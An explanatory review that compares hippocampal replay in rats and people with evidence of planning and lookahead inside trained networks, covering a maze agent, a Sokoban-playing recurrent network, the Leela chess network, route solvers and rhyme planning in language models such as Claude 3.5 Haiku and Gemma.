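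The agent is a recurrent network of 100 units. Its inputs include its location, the walls, its last action and its last reward. Its main output is its policy, a probability for each action it could take next. Four of the actions are moves, and the fifth starts a rollout, which is a simulated walk through the maze:

1. The network draws a move from its own policy.
2. A learned model of the maze predicts where that move would lead.
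3. The prediction becomes the network's next input, and the cycle repeats for up to eight moves, or until the walk reaches the square where the model expects the goal.
4. The list of simulated moves, and whether they reached the goal, enters the network as an extra input before its next action.

A real move takes 400 milliseconds of the episode and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout saves time overall only if it reduces the number of moves by more than 0.3 on average. Nobody told the agent when to use rollouts. After 8 million training episodes, it chose one about 30 per cent of the time.

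The researchers then froze the weights, so a rollout could affect behaviour only through the network's hidden state. They forced one rollout just after the agent first found the goal, resampling from the same starting point to get either a successful rollout or a failed one. The agent was more likely to make the first simulated move after a successful rollout and less likely to after a failed one. Forcing more rollouts also shortened the agent's route back to the goal, with gains up to at least 15 rollouts. The benefit was much smaller when the rollouts ran but their results never reached the network, so extra processing time explains little of it.

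This comes close to deliberation in the neuroscientists' sense, because the agent simulates an option and the outcome changes its choice in the right direction. The agent learned the model of the maze, when to run rollouts and how to use their results, but its designers wrote the procedure that chains the simulated moves together and gave the result its own input channel. So the study provides no evidence that a network would develop a replay-like signal unprompted, though it is good evidence of what such a signal could do for an agent.

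Two later models of the hippocampus also use sequences for navigation. *REMI* (2025) plans a route by joining local steps, and *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection* (2026) connects sequences to a simulated animal's choice of action.

### How well the agent matches people and rats

Jensen and colleagues had 94 people play the same maze game online. To estimate how much of each response time was thinking, they measured how long people took just to see and respond in separate episodes that displayed the best route. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a trial. The agent used more rollouts in the same situations.

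People's thinking time did correlate with the agent's probability of starting a rollout, but only weakly (0.19 on average). Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation with thinking time (0.27), and after the researchers corrected for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.07. Much of the resemblance may arise simply because longer routes take longer to plan, which many other models of planning would also predict.

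For the comparison with rats, Jensen and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Widloski and Foster made in an arena with movable barriers. They called a replay successful if it reached the home well without crossing a barrier. The first step of a successful replay matched the rat's next step more often than the first step of an unsuccessful one did. This was true on trips home but not on trips to a random well, where the rat couldn't know which replays were successful.

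A rat that already meant to go the right way could produce both the successful replay and the correct step, so the researchers also compared successive replays within one pause. If each replay improves the policy that generates the next, later replays should reach home more often. The third replay reached home more often than the first (p = 0.009), but the evidence that the second did too was weaker (p = 0.068).

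Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this test may be biased because it used only pauses with at least three replays. If rats tend to stop after a successful replay, the first two replays in these pauses will mostly have failed, and the third will look better by comparison. In the agent, they could rule this out by drawing a second rollout each time, which they scored but never fed back to the network. This control isn't possible in rats, but the researchers think the problem is probably small, since the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway and had no reason to cut their replays short.

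### Sequences from a network that only tracks position

Sequences can also arise without a rollout procedure. *Replay as wavefronts and theta sequences as bump oscillations* (Kang and DeWeese, 2019) found that a standard model of grid cells produces both theta sequences and replay. Modellers usually set the connections in such models by hand, so it is unclear whether a network would learn to produce these sequences.

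In *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to track a simulated animal's position. The networks received only the animal's velocity, so they had to add up its movements to output the right pattern of place-cell activity. Random noise disturbed every unit at every step. When the researchers removed the input and left the noise, the represented position wandered smoothly around the arena, much as it had during the task.

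Their mathematics explains why. A network that tracks position as well as it can at each step, despite the noise, changes its activations r as follows:

Δr = D⁺ Δf + σ² Δt · ∇ log p(r) + noise

The first term tracks the animal's movement. Δf is the change in the correct output, which the network computes from the velocity, and D⁺ converts this into a change in activations. The second term corrects for noise. p(r) is how often the network is in state r during the task, σ is the size of the noise, Δt is the length of a step, and the gradient ∇ points towards more common states.

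Suppose the network has one unit, whose activity during the task follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. The gradient is then (5 − r)/4. If noise pushes the activity up to 9, the gradient is −1 and the activity falls. At 3, the gradient is 0.5 and the activity rises. Without input, the first term disappears, but noise keeps changing the activity and the correction keeps returning it to familiar values. This process is called Langevin sampling, and over time the activity covers about the same range as during the task. In a full network, the familiar states form a map of the arena, and the activity drifts across it.

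The theory predicts an exact match only if the noise variance doubles when the input stops, but in practice the results held without this. Noise during training mattered more. Networks trained and run without noise still returned to familiar states, but each run covered less of the arena. When the researchers added noise to networks trained without it, the decoded position jumped erratically.

To measure the resemblance, Krishna and colleagues decoded positions from the most active output cells and compared where they fell with and without input, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

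D = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

In this formula, p(x) is the share of time at position x during the task, and q(x) is the share without input. D is 0 when the two match. D was low for trained networks and higher when the researchers compared them with random ones. When the training paths kept to a ring around the centre of the arena, the activity without input did too.

However, this measure ignores order, so a path from A through B to C gets the same score as its reverse. The theory also predicts only which states will recur, not their order. In a second task, networks tracked the direction of a simulated head that turned mostly anticlockwise. Without input, their activity partly kept turning anticlockwise but sometimes reversed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that networks revisit familiar states than that they replay particular routes.

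### Sequences from a network that predicts what comes next

Daniel Levenstein and colleagues trained networks on a richer task in *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* (2024). A simulated agent moves through a grid of coloured tiles and walls, and its visual field covers the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it. The network receives the current view and the agent's action, which it doesn't choose, and has to predict the coming views.

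Every form of predictive training produced units that respond to particular places, but only some produced replay. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interview *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), Levenstein recalls being stuck for quite a while with a network that had place cells but no replay. To produce replay, the network needed recurrent connections and information about which way the agent was facing, and it had to predict several steps ahead instead of one. Under these conditions, its states formed a continuous map with the geometry of the environment, and they moved across that map when the network received no input.

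The researchers judged these sequences by how closely they matched the statistics of waking movement and the paths the agent had taken. The sequences could revisit recent locations and ranged from close copies of experienced paths to new ones. A made-up head-direction signal could steer them.

*Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) notes that hiding some of the input during training also made the sequences more coherent. If the network receives input only at every third step, it has to continue the sequence by itself for the two steps between. Learning to do this teaches it part of what it needs to run without input.

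Some networks may not need to predict several steps ahead to produce replay-like sequences. *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* (2024) reports replay and phase precession in a model of region CA3 that learned to predict only its next input. This may not conflict with the result from the network that did need to predict several steps ahead, because the two models differ in design and inputs.

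In *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation*, Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues (2025) also obtained something like theta sweeps by training a network to roll its predictions forward as the agent moved. The position represented in the network swept ahead of the agent, and the network learned the map from less sensory data than other networks that predicted sequences. The sweep is less surprising than the replay, since the network was trained to predict the future repeatedly. Still, the result adds to the case that sweeps could help an animal map its surroundings whether or not it has a choice to make.

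These sweeps do represent the future, so a probe that detected them would be right about their content. But they don't show that the network was weighing options, because it had no options to choose between. In later work, which Adrien Peyrache presented in January 2026 (World Wide's *Multi-step prediction*), a simulated animal does use such a map to act. The map helps the animal work out where it is and provides a learning signal for its progress towards a remembered goal. Neither use requires the animal to simulate a route before choosing.

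### When noise looks like a comparison of two arms

Krishna's theory assumes that the chance of finding the animal at each place stays the same over time. That suits an animal wandering an arena, but on a trip from a start to a goal, the animal's likely position depends on how long ago it left. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that the best correction for noise then changes during the trip.

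*Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, a November 2026 version of the work, describes networks trained to track paths through a T-maze, among other tasks. During the task, each path ran from a starting point to an endpoint and stayed there. Without input, the networks' sequences did much the same. The researchers then added adaptation, the fatigue that also produces alternating sweeps in models of the hippocampus. With adaptation, some sequences left the first endpoint and went on to another, or returned to one they had already visited.

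To an observer with a decoder, this would look much like a rat considering one arm of a maze and then the other, even though the network had no reward, goal or turn to make. A shuffle test would not prevent this misreading, because the sequence does follow the learned map and scrambling the units would destroy it. The test would correctly detect a path, but it would not show that the network was deliberating.

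Speed doesn't settle whether a network is planning either, because a network can run through a path faster than it learned it without planning anything. Adaptation usually slowed the sequences down, so the researchers added momentum, which carries part of each recent change in activity forward into the next step. With momentum, sequences reached their endpoints in up to 30 per cent less time than the original paths, or up to about 1.4 times as fast. That is much less than the 20-fold compression in older estimates of rat replay, but within the range of the slower sequences that Denovellis and colleagues found.

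### Has anyone looked for replay in a trained agent or a transformer?

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used methods from neuroscience to study a recurrent agent that had to survive in a large simulated landscape by searching for food and water, avoiding predators and sleeping. A linear probe on the agent's 512 hidden units could estimate its position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than a baseline built from its average movement. The researchers take this as a sign of long-range planning.

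The evidence for planning is weak. The agent often returned to its starting point and to places where it had found food, so its current position is probably a good predictor of where it will be later. A stronger baseline would predict the future position from the current position and direction of movement. The agent had also received extra training to report its current position, and without that training the probe did no better than chance. The probe decoded one future position at a time, so it could not show whether the network represented several in sequence.

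For transformers, the most relevant study is Fang and Rajan (2025), *From Memories to Maps*. They trained a three-layer transformer to read a record of another agent's exploration of a new maze and then output the best move from a given square. In a 5 × 5 grid, it performed almost as well as possible once the record included a single reward. It took shortcuts in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random moves. Fang and Rajan conclude that the model stores intermediate results in its activations for the remembered steps and retrieves them when choosing a move. They describe the pattern of retrieval as consistent with hippocampal replay.

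This can be replay only in a loose sense. The transformer chooses each move in one pass through three layers, and the main grid tests began at least six steps from the goal, so it cannot have gone through the route one square per layer. Fang and Rajan also found signs that it had learned the geometry of the grid, so its shortcuts could come from a goal vector.

No published study appears to have applied the full method used to detect replay in rats, including path scores and shuffle tests, to a transformer or to an agent trained to choose actions. Researchers who study game-playing agents have instead mostly used probes to look for future moves in the network's activity, then changed that activity to see whether the network plays differently.

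## Do game-playing networks compute moves ahead?

Some game-playing networks do compute moves ahead. The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. This makes looking ahead valuable, and researchers can compare what a network represents with what it later does. The evidence from chess networks and route-planning networks is less complete.

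### More thinking time solves more puzzles

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no search procedure. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. At each update, the network recomputes a square's numbers from those of the square and its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board. The version that most later studies examined has three layers and runs them three times before every move:

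s(t) = f( f( f( s(t−1), i(t) ), i(t) ), i(t) )

Here s(t−1) is the hidden state left over from the previous move, i(t) is the network's encoding of the current board, and each application of f is one tick. Because the hidden state carries over, the network can start forming a plan before one move and continue it before the next.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels. Guez and colleagues then made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which gave it up to 30 more ticks of computation on an unchanged board. Waiting helped it solve about 5 per cent more of these levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve when it had to wait.

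We would expect this if the network were searching for a solution, but many other computations also improve with repetition. The experiment therefore doesn't show which computation the network was performing.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of DRC and looked at where the extra time helped. On levels that the network solved only after waiting six steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without the wait. The wait seems to have stopped it from making an easy push that blocked a later one.

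The agent also sometimes walked in a small circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels. Most of the circling therefore probably served to gain extra ticks of computation, which makes it the closest thing to vicarious trial and error that anyone has found in an artificial network.

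### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. If we draw the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

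The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the network's activations, but that comparison is not very demanding, since a simple probe that sees a wall or a box on one square has little information. The changes in the predictions during thinking time are more informative. Over 15 extra ticks at the start of a level, the predictions agreed more and more closely with what the agent later did. In some examples, the arrows first showed a direct route to a target and then switched to a longer one when the direct route was blocked. The arrows also changed when the researchers made walls appear or disappear during a level. These examples are evidence that the plan depends on obstacles and not only on the direction of the goal, but they were selected, and there is no count of how often the network adapted.

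Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to identify at least 90 per cent of the agent's box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

To test whether the agent used these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they added random vectors of similar size. In levels where the routes were for a box, the agent moved it along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random vectors.

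These levels were simple and made for the purpose. In a harder test on standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of a box's next push and succeeded in 49 per cent of cases. Some of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a dead end. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without stranding the box, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

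The simple levels are the better test of lookahead. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square the box was on, which mostly changed the next move. Bush and colleagues also edited squares the agent had not yet reached, and this changed the route it took from the start, so their result meets the criterion of use.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that one can read the plan without a probe. A layer holds several numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. DRC has 96 channels, and 59 of them represent future movement. The researchers call these path channels. One, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

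Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. There are more path channels, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced success by 41 per cent.

Some path channels represent moves in the next ten steps or so, and others represent later ones. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the network transfers it to a short-term channel.

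The network extends its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a square's neighbours affect it. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the process, the network first marks "push right" on squares 1 and 6. A forward kernel then extends the mark from square 1 to 2, while a backward kernel extends the other from 6 to 5. After one more round, the marks reach squares 3 and 4, completing the route. The forward kernel alone would have taken five rounds. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a route usually goes straight until something stops it.

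Now suppose there is a wall on square 4. A push to the right from square 3 is impossible, so the network gives square 3 a negative value. The backward kernel carries this value to square 2 and then to square 1, where it weakens the push to the right. A different route can then replace this one. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

They also followed a real plan tick by tick, in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Parts of both routes appeared almost at once, and the "down" and "right" channels were about equally active on the box's square. Over the following ticks, the kernels extended both routes from both ends and added the corners, while the channels for different directions suppressed each other. "Down" became dominant on the box's square before the agent's second move, because the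 weights slightly favour it. The kernels kept extending and stabilising the plan until about the third move. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

### How far this resembles a sweep

A route growing from a box towards its target resembles a forward sweep, and one growing from the target resembles reverse replay from a reward. The negative values that run back from a wall resemble the value updates in theories of reverse replay.

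However, a theta sweep moves from place to place, whereas in DRC the earlier squares of a route stay active as later ones join them. Each route grows from the box and the target at once, not from the agent's own position, and routes for several boxes can grow at the same time.

DRC also handles alternatives differently from rats. Rats' sweeps alternate between two arms of a maze, whereas both routes in the Sokoban example were active at the same time until one permanently suppressed the other. The absence of a sweep in DRC would therefore not be evidence against lookahead, just as it would not be in a transformer that searches in parallel.

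It is less clear whether DRC compares plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held several plans at once or estimated the value of each, though they reported this with low confidence. The later discovery of two competing routes shows that it can hold more than one plan. But the routes compete more on speed than on calculated reward. The path channels do not record a route's length. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

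This is still close to deliberation as neuroscientists define it. The network represents two courses of action, and an obstacle far along one of them can weaken that course's representation at the point of choice. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call DRC a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal through internal search. They point out that this goal differs slightly from the training objective, because training penalised every step but the path channels don't represent path length.

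The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other copies of the network, trained from different starting weights, so the findings aren't specific to one copy. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without recurrence. But all of these games take place on a small grid, and DRC's hidden state is designed to have the same shape as the board. It is unclear how often a network without that advantage would learn to plan.

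### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines the network with a separate search program. The network has layers but no ticks. On its own, a network of this kind has reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the network learns to match how often the search program visited each possible move. It could do this by learning to look ahead, or by learning which kinds of move a search tends to favor.

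Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which lookahead was likely, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and threw out those that a much smaller network could solve. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela got right and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn captures it, and the knight move makes sense only because White can then move a rook to h4 for checkmate.

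The researchers then used activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the best move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. In the example, the important square should be h4, where the rook will land two moves after the knight.

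| What they replaced in layer 10 | Average fall in log odds of the correct move | Effect on a move that had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The square of the player's follow-up move | 1.88 | Falls to 13% |
| The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role | 0.55 | Falls to about 37% |

One of the network's 360 attention heads seems to carry much of this information back to the present move. An attention head copies information between squares, with a weight for each pair of squares. This head often had a large weight from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

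Other heads follow how the pieces move. A "knight head" connects squares a knight's move apart. When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook would move to, so the network couldn't use what a rook there could do next. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. I think this would be hard to explain if the network had only recognised that the square was important, because the effect depended on which piece was going to be there.

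Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the square of the follow-up move. It scores every square y by comparing its activations with those on the square of the first move:

P(y) = softmax over y of [ (U h(y)) · (V h(first)) + c ]

Here h(y) and h(first) are the activations on the two squares, U and V are matrices that the probe learns, c is a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone cannot explain the higher accuracy. The 92 per cent figure depends on the choice of puzzles, since each has a single best line that Leela finds.

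These results meet the criteria of future content and use. They also show a kind of order across the layers, from the follow-up move back to the first move. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer sequences. The follow-up in the earlier experiments is the third move, counting both players' moves. Cruz found that the squares of the fifth and seventh moves could also affect the network's choice. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on a random network.

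The effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The head that carries information back mattered most when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. It also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in longer puzzles that did not end in checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The same patterns of squares produced similar effects at the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network may reuse one mechanism to look different numbers of moves ahead.

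To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about a half. If the network weighs both lines, damaging the follow-up in one should make the other more likely. Patching the follow-up square in one line did often raise the odds of the first move in the other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, but they are the best evidence that Leela represents more than one future and that both affect its choice. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela, using a different method that replaces the network's layers with sparser ones whose parts are easier to interpret.

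Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't show whether Leela is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. Such a rule would make h4 important even if the network didn't work out the position after each move. The rook-head experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, and learning a different rule for every combination of squares and pieces would take a lot of training. But a flexible enough set of patterns would be hard to distinguish from a short search.

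### Do selected puzzles overstate lookahead?

Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles. They removed positions that simple rules could solve and those where Leela failed, and the puzzles were already more tactical than ordinary chess. A critic could reasonably say that they tested for lookahead only where they were most likely to find it.

The researchers reply that they never claimed Leela looks ahead in every position. Studying positions that call for lookahead is a fair way to test whether a network can do it, just as neuroscientists study rats at forks in a maze. They also chose their filters by looking at puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. The filtering can't easily explain why one square mattered so much more than the others.

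The filtering did affect the size of the results, however. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the remaining selected puzzles, nearly all the effects were weaker, and for the head that carries information back, the 4,095 other weights mattered more than the one the researchers had singled out.

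Cruz answers the charge of cherry-picking by noting that the analysis covered every puzzle type with at least 50 examples. This is a good answer to the worry that some types were left out, but the three- and five-move puzzles came from the same filtered set, so they don't show how Leela chooses moves in ordinary positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned priors, the network's preferences for certain moves, override lookahead in the same network. If so, Leela could compute a good continuation and still play something else. The chess results therefore establish that lookahead occurs and affects some choices, but give no estimate of how often.

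The objection is weaker for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues ran their interventions on specially built levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues used standard level sets and found that much of the network's success on them depended on the path channels.

### Routes through a set of points

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) compared networks that solve the travelling salesman problem in different ways. The problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. Three networks, AM, POMO and LEHD, build a tour by choosing one point after another.

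On maps of 100 randomly scattered points, POMO's tours were 0.85 per cent longer than the best possible and LEHD's were 0.57 per cent longer. Despite these similar scores, the two networks appear to work differently. POMO tends to go clockwise round its starting point, moving repeatedly between the outer and inner parts of the map, whatever the details of the layout. AM does something similar anticlockwise. On maps of 500 points, POMO's tours were 34 per cent longer than the best possible, compared with 1.6 per cent for LEHD.

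The researchers trained probes to predict which point each network would visit several steps later. Accuracy fell sharply after the next point for AM and POMO, and more slowly for LEHD. The figures below are for the second-to-last layer on maps of 100 points.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | 96% | 86% | 58% | 33% | 22% | 17% |
| Only when the next point was not the nearest | 83% | 68% | 39% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

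The bottom row controls for the possibility that LEHD always goes to the nearest unvisited point, which would let a probe predict its route from distances alone. Accuracy drops when the next choice isn't the nearest point, but at one step it stays well above what a nearest-point rule would explain. The control is incomplete because the point after next could still be the one nearest to the next point.

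Askari and colleagues therefore tested whether LEHD uses the information. At each choice, they found the second most likely next point and the route the network would take from there. They strengthened the probe's signal for points two to five steps along that route, without altering the representations of the two points the network was choosing between. This shifted LEHD's preference towards the second option. Random changes and changes to points much farther along had little effect. So the representation of a later part of the route influences the present choice, as the criterion of use requires.

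Another experiment moved the later points on the alternative route closer together. This also made LEHD more likely to take that route, as it should if the network takes the length of the route into account. However, the change also put more points near the second option, so the network might just favour crowded areas. POMO responded much less.

The tour ends where it starts, so the researchers could test whether the route depends on the goal. They replaced LEHD's representation of the starting point with that of a point it had already visited. When the replacement lay in nearly the same direction as the real start, the network visited the remaining points in much the same order as before. When it lay in nearly the opposite direction, the new order was closer to the reverse of the old one. Direction mattered more than distance, so the network could be using something like a goal vector, similar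 to the rats' sweeps on the Honeycomb maze. The same replacement barely changed the order in which POMO visited the points.

### How the networks meet the criteria

| Network | Future content | Order | Alternatives | Changes with the goal | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC (Sokoban) | Yes, up to about 50 steps | Yes, routes grow over ticks from both ends | Yes, two routes at once | Yes, in examples with changing walls | Yes |
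| Leela (chess) | Yes, in selected puzzles | Partly, later moves matter in earlier layers | Probably, in puzzles with two good moves | Not tested | Yes, in selected puzzles |
| LEHD (routes) | Yes, for about four or five steps | Not shown | Yes, the second-best route affects the choice | Yes, but perhaps only by direction | Yes |
| AM and POMO (routes) | Little beyond the next step | Not shown | Not shown | Little change in POMO; some in AM | Little sign in POMO; not tested in AM |

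The gap for Leela exists partly because the aim in chess is always to win. Researchers could fill it by training one network on both ordinary chess and a version where players try to lose their pieces, with an input indicating the game. If they changed only that input, a network that looks ahead should represent a different follow-up move on the same board, and patching that representation should change its first move.

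## Do language models prepare for words they have not yet written?

Some language models choose a word early and write towards it, though in most of the models researchers have examined, this preparation seems to cover only a few words. Rhyming couplets have become the standard test. The two lines have to end in a rhyme, so a model could pick the rhyming word before it starts the second line and write towards it, or it could write the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

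### Rabbit or habit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write this line without much forethought and choose a rhyme when it reached the end.

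To see what the model was computing, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of it using features. These are units that are usually inactive and each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit".

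The imitation can differ from the real model, so the researchers checked the result by changing the real model's activity. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", found in another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". The same changes at other tokens did not affect the last word.

The words in the middle of the line are the best evidence of lookahead. In the original line, the "rabbit" feature also helped produce "like", which starts the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. So the representation of a later word affected the words before it, as the criterion of use requires.

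The team also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and 70 per cent of the new lines ended in the injected word. Some of these lines led up to the injected word better than others. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote a line about a meadow that ended in "green". A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the last word. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

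The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not plan every rhyme, or the imitation may have missed some plans. Maar and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, because the model is not public.

### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each of ten rhymes, the researchers collected 105 first lines. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated a steering vector from the model's average activations on the two sets of lines:

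v = 1.5 × [ mean h(new rhyme) − mean h(old rhyme) ]

Here h is the activity of one layer at one token near the end of the first line. They added v at that token only and let the model write the second line as usual. Without steering, for example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

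Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The main exceptions were two small models that already rhymed poorly.

A model could produce the new rhyme just by looking back at the first line when it reaches the end of the second. To test whether the model also chose the earlier words of the second line to suit the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then had the model finish what was left. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second read "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model chose those words to suit the rhyme, "And stood for years, enduring every" should lead to "trick", or another word with that sound, more often than lines from other couplets do. This held for all the models. Steered lines also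 led to their new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

Subject matter could explain some of the effect in the unsteered lines. A poem whose first line ends in "night" is likely to continue with darkness, and lines about darkness often end in "light". This explanation is less plausible for the steered lines, because the first line kept its original subject, although the steering vector might also carry some subject matter.

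The preparation may also start late. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the information about the rhyme forward. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, the researchers replaced only these two heads' activity in an unsteered run with their activity from a steered run. This reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the next word.

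These models probably store something closer to a sound than a word. Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, but could change the chance of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

### Choosing "an" for a coming "accountant"

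Articles allow a shorter and cleaner test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models descriptions of 458 jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked which article came next. The two smallest models always chose "a", which was right about three-quarters of the time. The model with 14 billion parameters also got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and the models in between improved with size.

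The small models could work out the answer but failed because they didn't use it in time to choose the verb. In a similar task about animals that leave, they calculated the right number but still wrote that there "are 1 dog" remaining.

In the largest model whose internals Hanna and Ameisen analysed, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had got it wrong, even in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Zeroing or multiplying the features for the upcoming word had little effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

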